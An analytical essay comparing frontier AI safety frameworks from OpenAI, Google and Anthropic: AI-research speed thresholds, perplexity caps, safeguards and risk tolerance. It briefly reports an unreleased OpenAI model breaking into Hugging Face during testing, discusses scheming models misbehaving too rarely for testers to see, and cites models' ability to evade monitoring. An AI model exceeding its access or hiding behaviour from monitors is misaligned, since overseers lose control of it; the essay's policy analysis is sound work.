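Google's lower threshold for AI research also depends on what has already happened. It applies once Google has used a model to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated "substantially" from historical rates. The higher threshold applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

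Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress becomes at least twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would have expected and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. In this second case, it must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial part of the reason, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

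In a footnote, Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of computing power three times as productive. Together these give a ninefold gain. Over two normal years the gains multiply to 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year rather than an 18-fold one.

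This is more demanding than it sounds because automated research mostly improves methods, while computing power depends on chips, buildings and electricity. If computing power still grew threefold in the fast year, methods would have to improve 27-fold, or three normal years' worth, to reach 81. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, and its example shows one reason why.

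OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold speed-up, is much higher. At Anthropic's illustrative pace, five normal years of progress would be a gain of nearly 60,000-fold, compared with 81-fold for two years. The comparison is rough because the companies measure progress differently and OpenAI's pace has to last only several months. But the gap is very large for two companies worried about the same thing, and neither explains why its multiple is the right one.

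It is also difficult to tell whether progress has doubled. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

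METR then examined the question from inside the company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's finding that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that a combined index of test scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of this.

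The uncertainty is too wide for anyone to distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2.03. A company that treated the threshold only as a number could argue for years about whether a model had crossed it. If the company knew what harm the doubling was meant to signal, it would at least know which way to lean when the evidence is close.

### Whether a speed can be dangerous

The companies mainly argue that people need time to find and fix problems. Suppose a thorough safety study takes eight weeks. At the 2024 pace implied by OpenAI's example, the study would finish twelve weeks before the next generation of models. At the Critical pace, two newer generations would already exist by the time it finished. The company would always be studying models it had already replaced, and might miss a dangerous ability in the ones it was using.

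Google is also concerned that someone who stole a model that could automate AI research, and who had enough computing power, might soon build far more capable models. Anthropic argues more broadly that faster AI research could bring forward every other threat the company worries about, including rapid advances in weapons.

But harm depends on whether oversight keeps up with AI progress, and the rate of progress measures only one side of that. If AI doubled the pace of both capability research and safety research, people might be no worse off. If progress stayed slow but nobody was paying attention, a model could still become dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the difference between crossing a threshold and facing the harm. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but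 thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

Speed limits are a fair reply to the objection. Driving at 100 kilometres an hour doesn't hurt anyone by itself, but it leaves less time to brake, and most people accept that the police shouldn't wait for a crash. Engineers set a lower limit on a blind bend, though, because drivers can't see as far ahead there. By contrast, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all define their AI research thresholds by what AI can do or how fast it is progressing, and consider oversight only afterwards, among the safeguards. The thresholds would be easier to justify if they also depended on how quickly the company could test a new model and detect bad behaviour.

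### Proposals to pace all of AI development

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discussed more general limits, which would slow development as a whole instead of targeting one dangerous ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed basing these limits partly on how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing between four equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, and they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge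 body of text.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until people reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

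Meta and Google start with a harm they can foresee and look for the capability that would lead to it, whereas Pachocki starts with a general measure of capability because he expects consequences that nobody can foresee. His approach addresses the main weakness of a list of threats, which is that it can't include what nobody has thought of. But no particular harm then determines where the limit should be, and the range of 0.68 to 0.7 comes instead from extrapolating recent progress.

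The companies do say what the limits are for. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* said that one of the company's goals was to find ways for people to remain part of the loop in which AI improves itself. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November under the names of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, stated the purpose in its title. It gave human control as the reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", and also as a reason to keep building AI.

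Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and judged perplexity by how well it would help avoid this. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. His purpose is narrower than OpenAI's and easier to apply, because an investigator could find out whether anyone was supervising the AI systems that trained the latest model, while people could keep disagreeing about whether humanity controls its future.

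By that standard, perplexity alone is a poor guide. It doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where rewards teach it to solve problems and write software. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's general measure of capability. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz similarly observes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

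A cap might slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that models with published weights keep gaining ability at about half the usual speed even when perplexity stays the same. He doesn't know whether this would hold for the leading companies' models. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to behave in ways their developers didn't intend.

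Companies could also stay within the limit without making their models weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Comparing models is difficult even when companies are honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to a limit than OpenAI's.

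Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is most directly connected to his purpose, since people can't oversee a system that can hide what it is doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes also reporting how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. A limit that combined these two measures would address the objection that a speed isn't a harm, because it would compare what AI can do with how well people can watch it.

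Neither company has yet derived a number from its purpose. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has specified neither the first limit nor the evidence a developer would need to get past it. Larsen and his co-authors aren't very worried that the limit isn't tied to particular dangers. They think poor alignment, weak security and an unprepared society are already reason enough to slow down, so the exact position of the first limit matters less than having one. That is a good argument for setting a limit close to where the leading models are now, but it helps less in deciding when to lift the limit, because a developer that asks to go further will need to know what it has to prove.

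## What the required safeguards are tied to

Once a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer has to protect people from what the model can do. The developer can commit in advance to particular measures, such as a filter on questions about pathogens, or to a result, such as novices still being unable to make a biological weapon. Anthropic promises measures for its own models and recommends a result for the industry. OpenAI promises a result and specifies measures only for security. Google promises to follow a process that ends with a judgment about the result. Each company decides for itself whether it has done enough.

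### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic built its early policies around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own list of required controls. The ASL-3 controls were stricter than those for ASL-2 and mainly addressed people with modest resources who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. When it announced version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had written these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to choose safeguards for models several generations away.

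In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote ASL-3 to be "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". It replaced the details of particular safeguards with overall standards the safeguards had to meet. Any system open to general use still had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to get around the protections.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and counts it among the policy's successes. The need to comply pushed the company to develop better classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. ASL-3 had already been an outcome-focused standard for seven months by then, so the improvement seems to have come from having to achieve a result before releasing its most capable models, rather than from a detailed list of safeguards.

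That same month, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model's weights. Anthropic was concerned about harm from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It argued that a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's protections on almost any request, was more likely to cause that harm than theft was, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Readers can test this argument because Anthropic stated the harm it started from. One weakness is that a single thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

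In February 2026 Anthropic stopped using AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to define what future models will need, though it still uses the term for the protections on its current models. It had found lists of controls "overly rigid" and worried that competitors might not take the same precautions. It also doubted that one company could meet the higher levels alone, and cited as an example the scale of security levels for model weights published by RAND, a research organisation. Level 5 on that scale is supposed to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions, and RAND calls it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

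*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, gives another justification for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to do so.

### One threshold in two columns

Version 3 has a three-column table. The left column describes each threshold, the middle one summarises Anthropic's own plans, and the right one contains the company's recommendations for the whole industry. The first row covers models that can help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

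In the industry column, Anthropic recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the developer's products or by stealing its weights. Anthropic says this will "likely require" the developer to restrict what the model does or detect misuse quickly, and to make a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably defeat these measures. It will also likely require precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of software updates.

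This outcome standard also requires the developer to show in advance that the harm won't become more likely. That suits attacks so rare that several years without one would prove little. But whether a developer meets the standard depends largely on what counts as "strong", and Anthropic has no test for that.

In its own column, Anthropic lists the measures it will keep in place: protections at least as good as ASL-3, including classifiers no weaker than its first ones, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, bounties for people who find jailbreaks, and security controls. The details may change as long as the protections remain at least as robust. Anthropic also expects to keep meeting the industry standard, but says it "cannot make guarantees" because attackers keep adapting.

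Suppose someone posts a jailbreak on a forum that defeats every classifier Anthropic has ever built. Anthropic would still have kept to the part of its plan that requires its current classifiers to be no weaker than its first ones, because the jailbreak defeats both. But any novice who read the post could get help with a weapon, so nobody could make a strong argument that small teams were no more dangerous than before. Until Anthropic fixed the problem, it would be failing only this second standard, which it hasn't promised to meet. It would presumably hurry to find a fix, and its plan includes continual searches for jailbreaks.

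Anthropic is right that nobody can guarantee a result against attackers who keep learning. But a company could promise what it will do when it finds that its safeguards no longer achieve the result, such as restricting access to the model until it can again make the case that they do. Anthropic's firmest promise here is to discuss, in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, whether it has crossed a threshold and whether it believes it is meeting the industry standard for that threshold.

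Anthropic is less confident about two of the other three thresholds. For new kinds of weapon, it recommends that even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. It plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers about them, but doesn't say in that row whether it expects this to be enough. For automated research, it recommends protections that hold against groups backed by the strongest states and against the developer's own CEO, but it expects only to "lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk. It could do that and still fall far short of the recommendation.

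### OpenAI's sufficiency test

OpenAI ties its required safeguards to a result. Before it deploys a model that has reached a High threshold, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. At a Critical threshold, this test also applies during development, and OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

The company's staff start with the harm, identify the plausible ways it could happen in a planned deployment, and choose safeguards for each. They then decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and how well it has to work.

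A calculation with invented numbers shows why they need to know the route to the harm before they can set that last figure. Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and a terrorist can try 500 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is more than 99 percent. If OpenAI instead notices the terrorist and permanently closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 18 percent. The real danger would be smaller in both cases, because one answer isn't enough to build a weapon. But the filter is equally good in both, so nobody could judge whether 99 percent was sufficient without knowing how many attempts an attacker gets.

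The staff put their findings in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group reads it with a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision.

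Appendix C of the framework gives examples of arguments that might pass the test. OpenAI could claim that the model will not give malicious users dangerous help whatever they try, that monitoring will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. At least one such claim has to cover every plausible known route to severe harm. OpenAI suggests safeguards and evidence for each claim. To support the claim about monitoring, for instance, it might use a second AI model to scan requests, and measure how quickly its staff fix newly discovered jailbreaks. It says these examples are not a "definitive checklist".

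OpenAI does have a list of security practices that it requires for every High model, including multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. The first practice is to study who might attack and how, so the list is partly tied to particular threats. But the same list applies whether a thief could use the model to help terrorists culture a pathogen or to speed up a rival's research.

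The list fits least well at the High threshold for self-improvement, where these security controls are the only specific safeguard OpenAI names. That threshold is also meant to leave time for progress on safety research and operations, but a company could meet this requirement without doing any safety research.

### Google's security levels and deployment process

Google sets its safeguards against theft and misuse in different ways. To protect model weights from theft, it recommends a minimum security level, based on RAND's scale, for each of its Critical Capability Levels. Google treats these security levels as goals rather than sets of measures. It adopts the principles in RAND's report for holding off different kinds of attacker but not the report's concrete benchmarks, and it expects its own concrete measures to change substantially.

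It also created its own level, 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This may include background checks, a team dedicated to insider risk, and exercises that simulate advanced hacking groups.

| Threshold | Level | Why the weights need protection | Why Google recommends no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2+ | Society can't easily build defences against some of these weapons | The people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
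| Cyberattacks | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Defenders can automate and society can adapt, so the cost to innovation isn't justified |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Misuse could cause harm on a severe scale | The harm develops slowly and society has defences |
| Accelerated AI research | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models | The acceleration comes from whole systems, so the weights alone are worth less |
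| Fully automated AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more capable models | Google accepts that the costs to innovation may be substantial |

Google's reasons show which kind of thief it has in mind. Its argument about weapons has the same gap as Anthropic's argument about insiders, because terrorists who can't steal a model could still use weights that a more capable thief had published. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that states might want the model but still recommends a level meant for weaker attackers. It says openly that it chose this level by weighing the harm against the burden of preventing it. The levels aren't strictly binding, since Google may go ahead with less security if it judges that adequate, for example because the security matches that of similar models.

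Google sets no levels for protections against misuse. It calls its approach "procedural" because these safeguards need repeated adjustment and depend on the capability in question. Staff develop a set of safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, they also write a safety case to show that severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level. Google's "appropriate governance function" reviews this work before release, and staff may revise it afterwards in response to incidents.

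Google's process is stricter than a purely procedural requirement because reviewers should approve a release only if the evidence suggests that any increase in the likelihood of harm is acceptable. The process therefore sets a standard for outcomes, but the reviewers decide how much of an increase is acceptable.

Google doesn't identify the reviewers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, welcomes the higher security level but criticises the governance section as thin. In that section, Google doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

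### The complaint that the standards are vague

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic calls OpenAI's High standard, which requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk, "super vague". That requirement would be right for a model with any dangerous capability, so it doesn't clarify what High in particular demands. The critic mainly objects that OpenAI never says how sure it has to be that its safeguards work.

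This matters most when the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI could argue, for example, that a model consistently avoids harmful actions, and could cite red-teaming among other evidence. The critic replies that a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that testers would never see one. If a model misbehaved in one task out of a million, testers who gave it 10,000 tasks would have a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but it would misbehave about 100 times over 100 million tasks after release. If OpenAI had to state the rate of misbehaviour it needed to rule out, the weakness of the test would be obvious.

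The same critic also dislikes OpenAI's security list, which suggests that lists aren't always easy to check. An auditor can easily confirm that employees log in with two forms of identification. But the list also contains broad principles, such as giving staff only the access they need, which a company can follow well or badly. The critic would prefer statements that outsiders could judge, such as that skilled testers had tried a particular attack and failed, or that OpenAI did not expect to withstand a particular kind of attacker.

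### The reply that detailed rules age badly

The companies reply that nobody can write the right details years in advance. Google says that it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's testing rules once specified that evaluators should use 1 percent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities and leave a sixfold buffer before a threshold. The company replaced both rules in 2024, explaining that new research can make specific methods outdated and that evaluation wasn't mature enough to justify a precise buffer.

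One of OpenAI's former rules about safeguards shows the problem more clearly. Under its 2023 framework, staff would test a model's safeguards by repeating the capability tests with the safeguards on. A model that refused to answer would get a low score and appear safe. OpenAI called this approach flawed and dropped it in the 2025 version. The critic of that version explains that safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a dangerous question, but attackers will use jailbreaks. OpenAI could have followed the old rule, recorded an excellent result, and still released a model that would help any terrorist who could jailbreak it.

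*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes the company's 2024 changes but agrees that exact safeguards are hard to choose in advance, so it is reasonable for Anthropic to promise something closer to a safety case. It argues that who judges the case then becomes very important, and that Anthropic had little more in place than a decision by its CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. It calls for strong external audits.

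The critic also applies what some people call the "LeCun test", after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for doubting that AI poses catastrophic risks. The test is whether a policy would be good enough if other AI companies adopted it. A developer who thought catastrophic risks were imaginary could sincerely judge almost any safeguards sufficient, but would still have to install a filter if the policy required one. A flexible standard therefore works best at companies that already take these risks seriously, which are the companies that need it least.

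### Who judges the result

Anthropic's version 3 does not fully answer that criticism. The company acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk mitigation "may be very different from another's" and says that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make that decision and then inform the board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

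About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy, but this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Other reviewers examine the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic has to commission a review of this kind only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and its public version omits important information.

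OpenAI's reviewers are no more independent. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Even an independent judge can make an honest mistake. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring it at the time because, by Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that matches safeguards to the estimated danger will fail when the estimate is too low.

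OpenAI responded with a much more rigid rule, which now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models above a certain capability. The system samples every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and uses about 20 percent extra computation. An auditor with access could check whether OpenAI was running it. Like other fixed requirements, the rule can be met and still fail, since an alert after 30 minutes is little use if the model can do harm in ten, but it doesn't depend on someone first recognising that a model is dangerous.

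A company can also keep an outcome standard and record the measures it currently relies on to meet it. Anthropic describes its safeguards in each risk report and promises either to keep to that description or to report noteworthy changes. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires the company to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Someone investigating a new jailbreak could use records like these to find out which measure had failed and how much of the company's argument had depended on it.

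## How much risk may remain, and whether rivals change the answer

A developer that releases a dangerous model accepts some residual risk, whether or not it writes down how much. A complete statement of its risk tolerance would give the size of the harm and the highest probability of that harm the developer will accept.

OpenAI defines how large a harm must be to count as severe, but on probability it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google's "acceptable" level and Anthropic's "strong argument" are no more exact. Under any of these wordings, an annual chance of one in a hundred could pass, as could one in a million, depending on who was judging.

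### Limits stated as risk

Regulators in older industries do give probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation rule that any failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, one such failure would happen about once a decade if airlines flew 100 million hours a year. In British nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

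Koessler and her co-authors, all from GovAI, call a limit of this kind a risk threshold. For AI, the limit might be that the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it directly sets how much risk is too much. It would also help a company spend its safety budget sensibly, because if the same limit applied to bioweapons and cyberattacks, staff could see which risk exceeded it by more. And a company that sets its limit early is less able to persuade itself, once a model is finished, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

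Nobody can estimate these risks well. Suppose an evaluator multiplies three figures: the number of people who would try to use a model for an attack, the chance that they get past its safeguards, and the chance that the attack then succeeds because of the model's help. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 27 times too high or too low. A company with a 1 percent limit and an estimate of 0.5 percent wouldn't know whether it had met the limit.

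A limit also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of risk, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. This partly undoes the benefit of choosing the limit early, because the company can still lower its estimate to stay under it. But if the company publishes the estimate, outsiders can at least challenge the assumptions behind it.

Somebody then has to choose the number, which means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide. A company's customers and shareholders get much of the benefit from a release, while a resulting pandemic would affect everyone.

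They advise using both risk and capability thresholds. A company would first set a limit on risk, then model how particular capabilities could lead to harm. It would estimate how capable an AI system could become before the risk exceeded the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. These estimates would help it set the capability threshold and the required safeguards, which it would then use for most decisions. Risk estimates could also inform release decisions directly, but shouldn't be the sole basis for them until the estimates become more reliable.

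This arrangement suits the current state of the science. Staff get a trigger they can test for, and anyone who doubts that it is in the right place can look up the limit it came from. The limit can be useful without being precise, because an evaluator who can't distinguish 0.5 percent from 1 percent may still be able to distinguish 1 percent from 50 percent.

### What twelve frameworks state

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI checked how far companies had got with this by December 2025. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion a score, with supporting quotations and a reason.

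Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company would score 51 percent overall if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion, but its scores would vary greatly between areas.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
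| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The last row includes risk tolerance, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining one. Stelling and colleagues objected to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions attached, though they would accept a condition in words that someone could check. A company can fix weak governance by copying a competitor or a bank, but few other AI companies have defined a risk tolerance well enough to copy.

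The researchers explain that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards determines how much risk remains. But outsiders can't easily examine an implicit tolerance, and they may not notice if it grows. A company that promised only "acceptable" risk could go from accepting one chance in 10,000 to one in 1,000 without changing its wording, while a company that had published the number would have to revise it.

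These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and they reflect whether commitments exist more than how good they are. The researchers add that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, with 33 indicators, compares the companies more broadly, while Stelling and colleagues examine the frameworks in more detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar criticism in 2025, objecting that no framework stated an acceptable level of residual risk.

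A number in a framework isn't necessarily a risk tolerance. In August 2025 xAI made it a condition of release that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. This is a standard for how well a safeguard performs on a test. To estimate the risk of an attack, xAI would also need to know how many people would try, how soon it would catch them and how much one answer would help them.

Anthropic and Google have rewritten their frameworks since December 2025, and the European Union's code of practice now calls for criteria for accepting risk. But neither company's current framework gives a probability, nor does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each company decides what risk is acceptable in some other way.

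### Google's acceptance rules

Google has rules for what it calls a "risk acceptance determination". Before releasing a model that has reached one of Google's thresholds for misuse, the company weighs considerations including how well the safeguards work, how widely people will be able to use the model, what other public models can do and how well protected they are, and how often people have tried to cause this kind of harm before.

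All of these bear on the size of the risk, but the historical record is the weakest, because Google's severe thresholds cover harms that are rare or have never happened. If the true chance of an attack were 2 percent a year, there would still be an 82 percent chance of ten years without one. Google says that safeguards wouldn't have to be so strong if the data suggested attempted misuse was unlikely, which is reasonable for common crimes but not for a man-made pandemic.

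None of the considerations establishes how much risk is acceptable. Google's glossary says its capability levels determine the acceptable level of risk, but a capability level can't show how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place.

Google does offer a principle, which is that safeguards should be in proportion to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". This combines two ideas. One is that a greater danger calls for stronger protection, which hardly anyone would dispute. The other is that the drawbacks of safeguards count against using them, so Google might accept more risk from a model if the safeguards would make it much less useful.

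The second idea, weighing risk against benefit, is also defensible. Societies accept some deaths from cars because people value driving, and a safeguard that blocked every question about viruses would get in the way of vaccine research. British nuclear regulation also lets operators consider cost, but no saving can justify a risk above one in 10,000. Google's rules set no such ceiling, so they would allow a very useful model to carry a very large risk if the reviewers thought the exchange proportionate.

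The rules are also looser in some settings. Google can accept weaker security for a model's weights if it decides that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks, though published weights can't be recalled. For misuse, the test of remaining risk applies only to releases outside the company, but for automated research and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend), it also covers high-risk internal uses. This difference makes sense because a model could undermine Google's own oversight without being released.

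Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", which nobody could avoid at present. But Google could use judgment to estimate a risk and still commit to a limit on how much of it to accept, rather than leaving that to judgment too.

### Anthropic's judgment of risks against benefits

Anthropic makes its decision at least partly in public, because its Risk Reports must explain whether it believes the benefits of its work justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage by AI systems and from known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of weapon as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

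Readers may interpret these words very differently. Suppose the harm is a pandemic that kills seven million people, the lower estimate for Covid-19. The expected toll is seven deaths a year if "very low" means one chance in a million per year, but 7,000 if it means one in a thousand. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when it chooses which threats to study.

In August the company went further. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month devoted a long chapter to harm from misaligned models. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it broke each part of the risk into three factors:

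> residual risk = probability that the problem occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

With invented values of 1 percent, seven million deaths and one tenth, the equation gives 7,000 expected deaths. Mowshowitz accepts that the equation is true by definition but doesn't know how anyone would measure its terms. It would still help a company with a numerical limit, because it shows the three quantities to estimate before comparing the risk with that limit.

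Anthropic concluded that its arguments supported a risk rating of "very low", but it settled on "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that this was worse than the February rating. One reason for the doubt, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), was that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

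Raising the rating when the evidence got weaker was sensible. Many companies would be tempted to treat a lack of bad results as good news. But Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what must happen at any rating, so a reader can't tell whether "moderate" would stop a release or whether the company would continue and explain that the benefits had also grown.

The benefits are therefore important, and Anthropic describes them at length. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70 to 75 percent, and more than 10,000 scientists used its connectors to the scientific literature over 28 days. It also develops safety methods that competitors can adopt, and gives governments and the public information that only a leading developer would have. It concluded from all this in February that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

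The ratings of risk come with no figure for the benefits, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test. Much of the argument also depends on Anthropic remaining a leading developer. On that view, any pause long enough for the company to lose its position would count as a loss to society, which makes such a pause hard to justify under the test. Anthropic says it doesn't want to preserve its position "at all costs". It adds that the discussion of benefits may have to carry more weight if risks rise. A limit chosen in advance would help most in that situation.

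### From one company's risk to everyone's

In version 2.2 of its policy, now replaced, Anthropic made a simpler promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The company now describes this as a promise about its own models, made regardless of whether other developers would do the same.

Version 3 replaced it because Anthropic had come to see catastrophic risk as a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on every developer and no company can get the result it wants by acting alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused development to build better safeguards while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would determine how fast the field moved. The careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence everyone else,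 so its pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The argument relies on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. If a criminal can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, withholding a well-protected one won't prevent much crime. A model that would be considered dangerous on its own may therefore add almost no risk.

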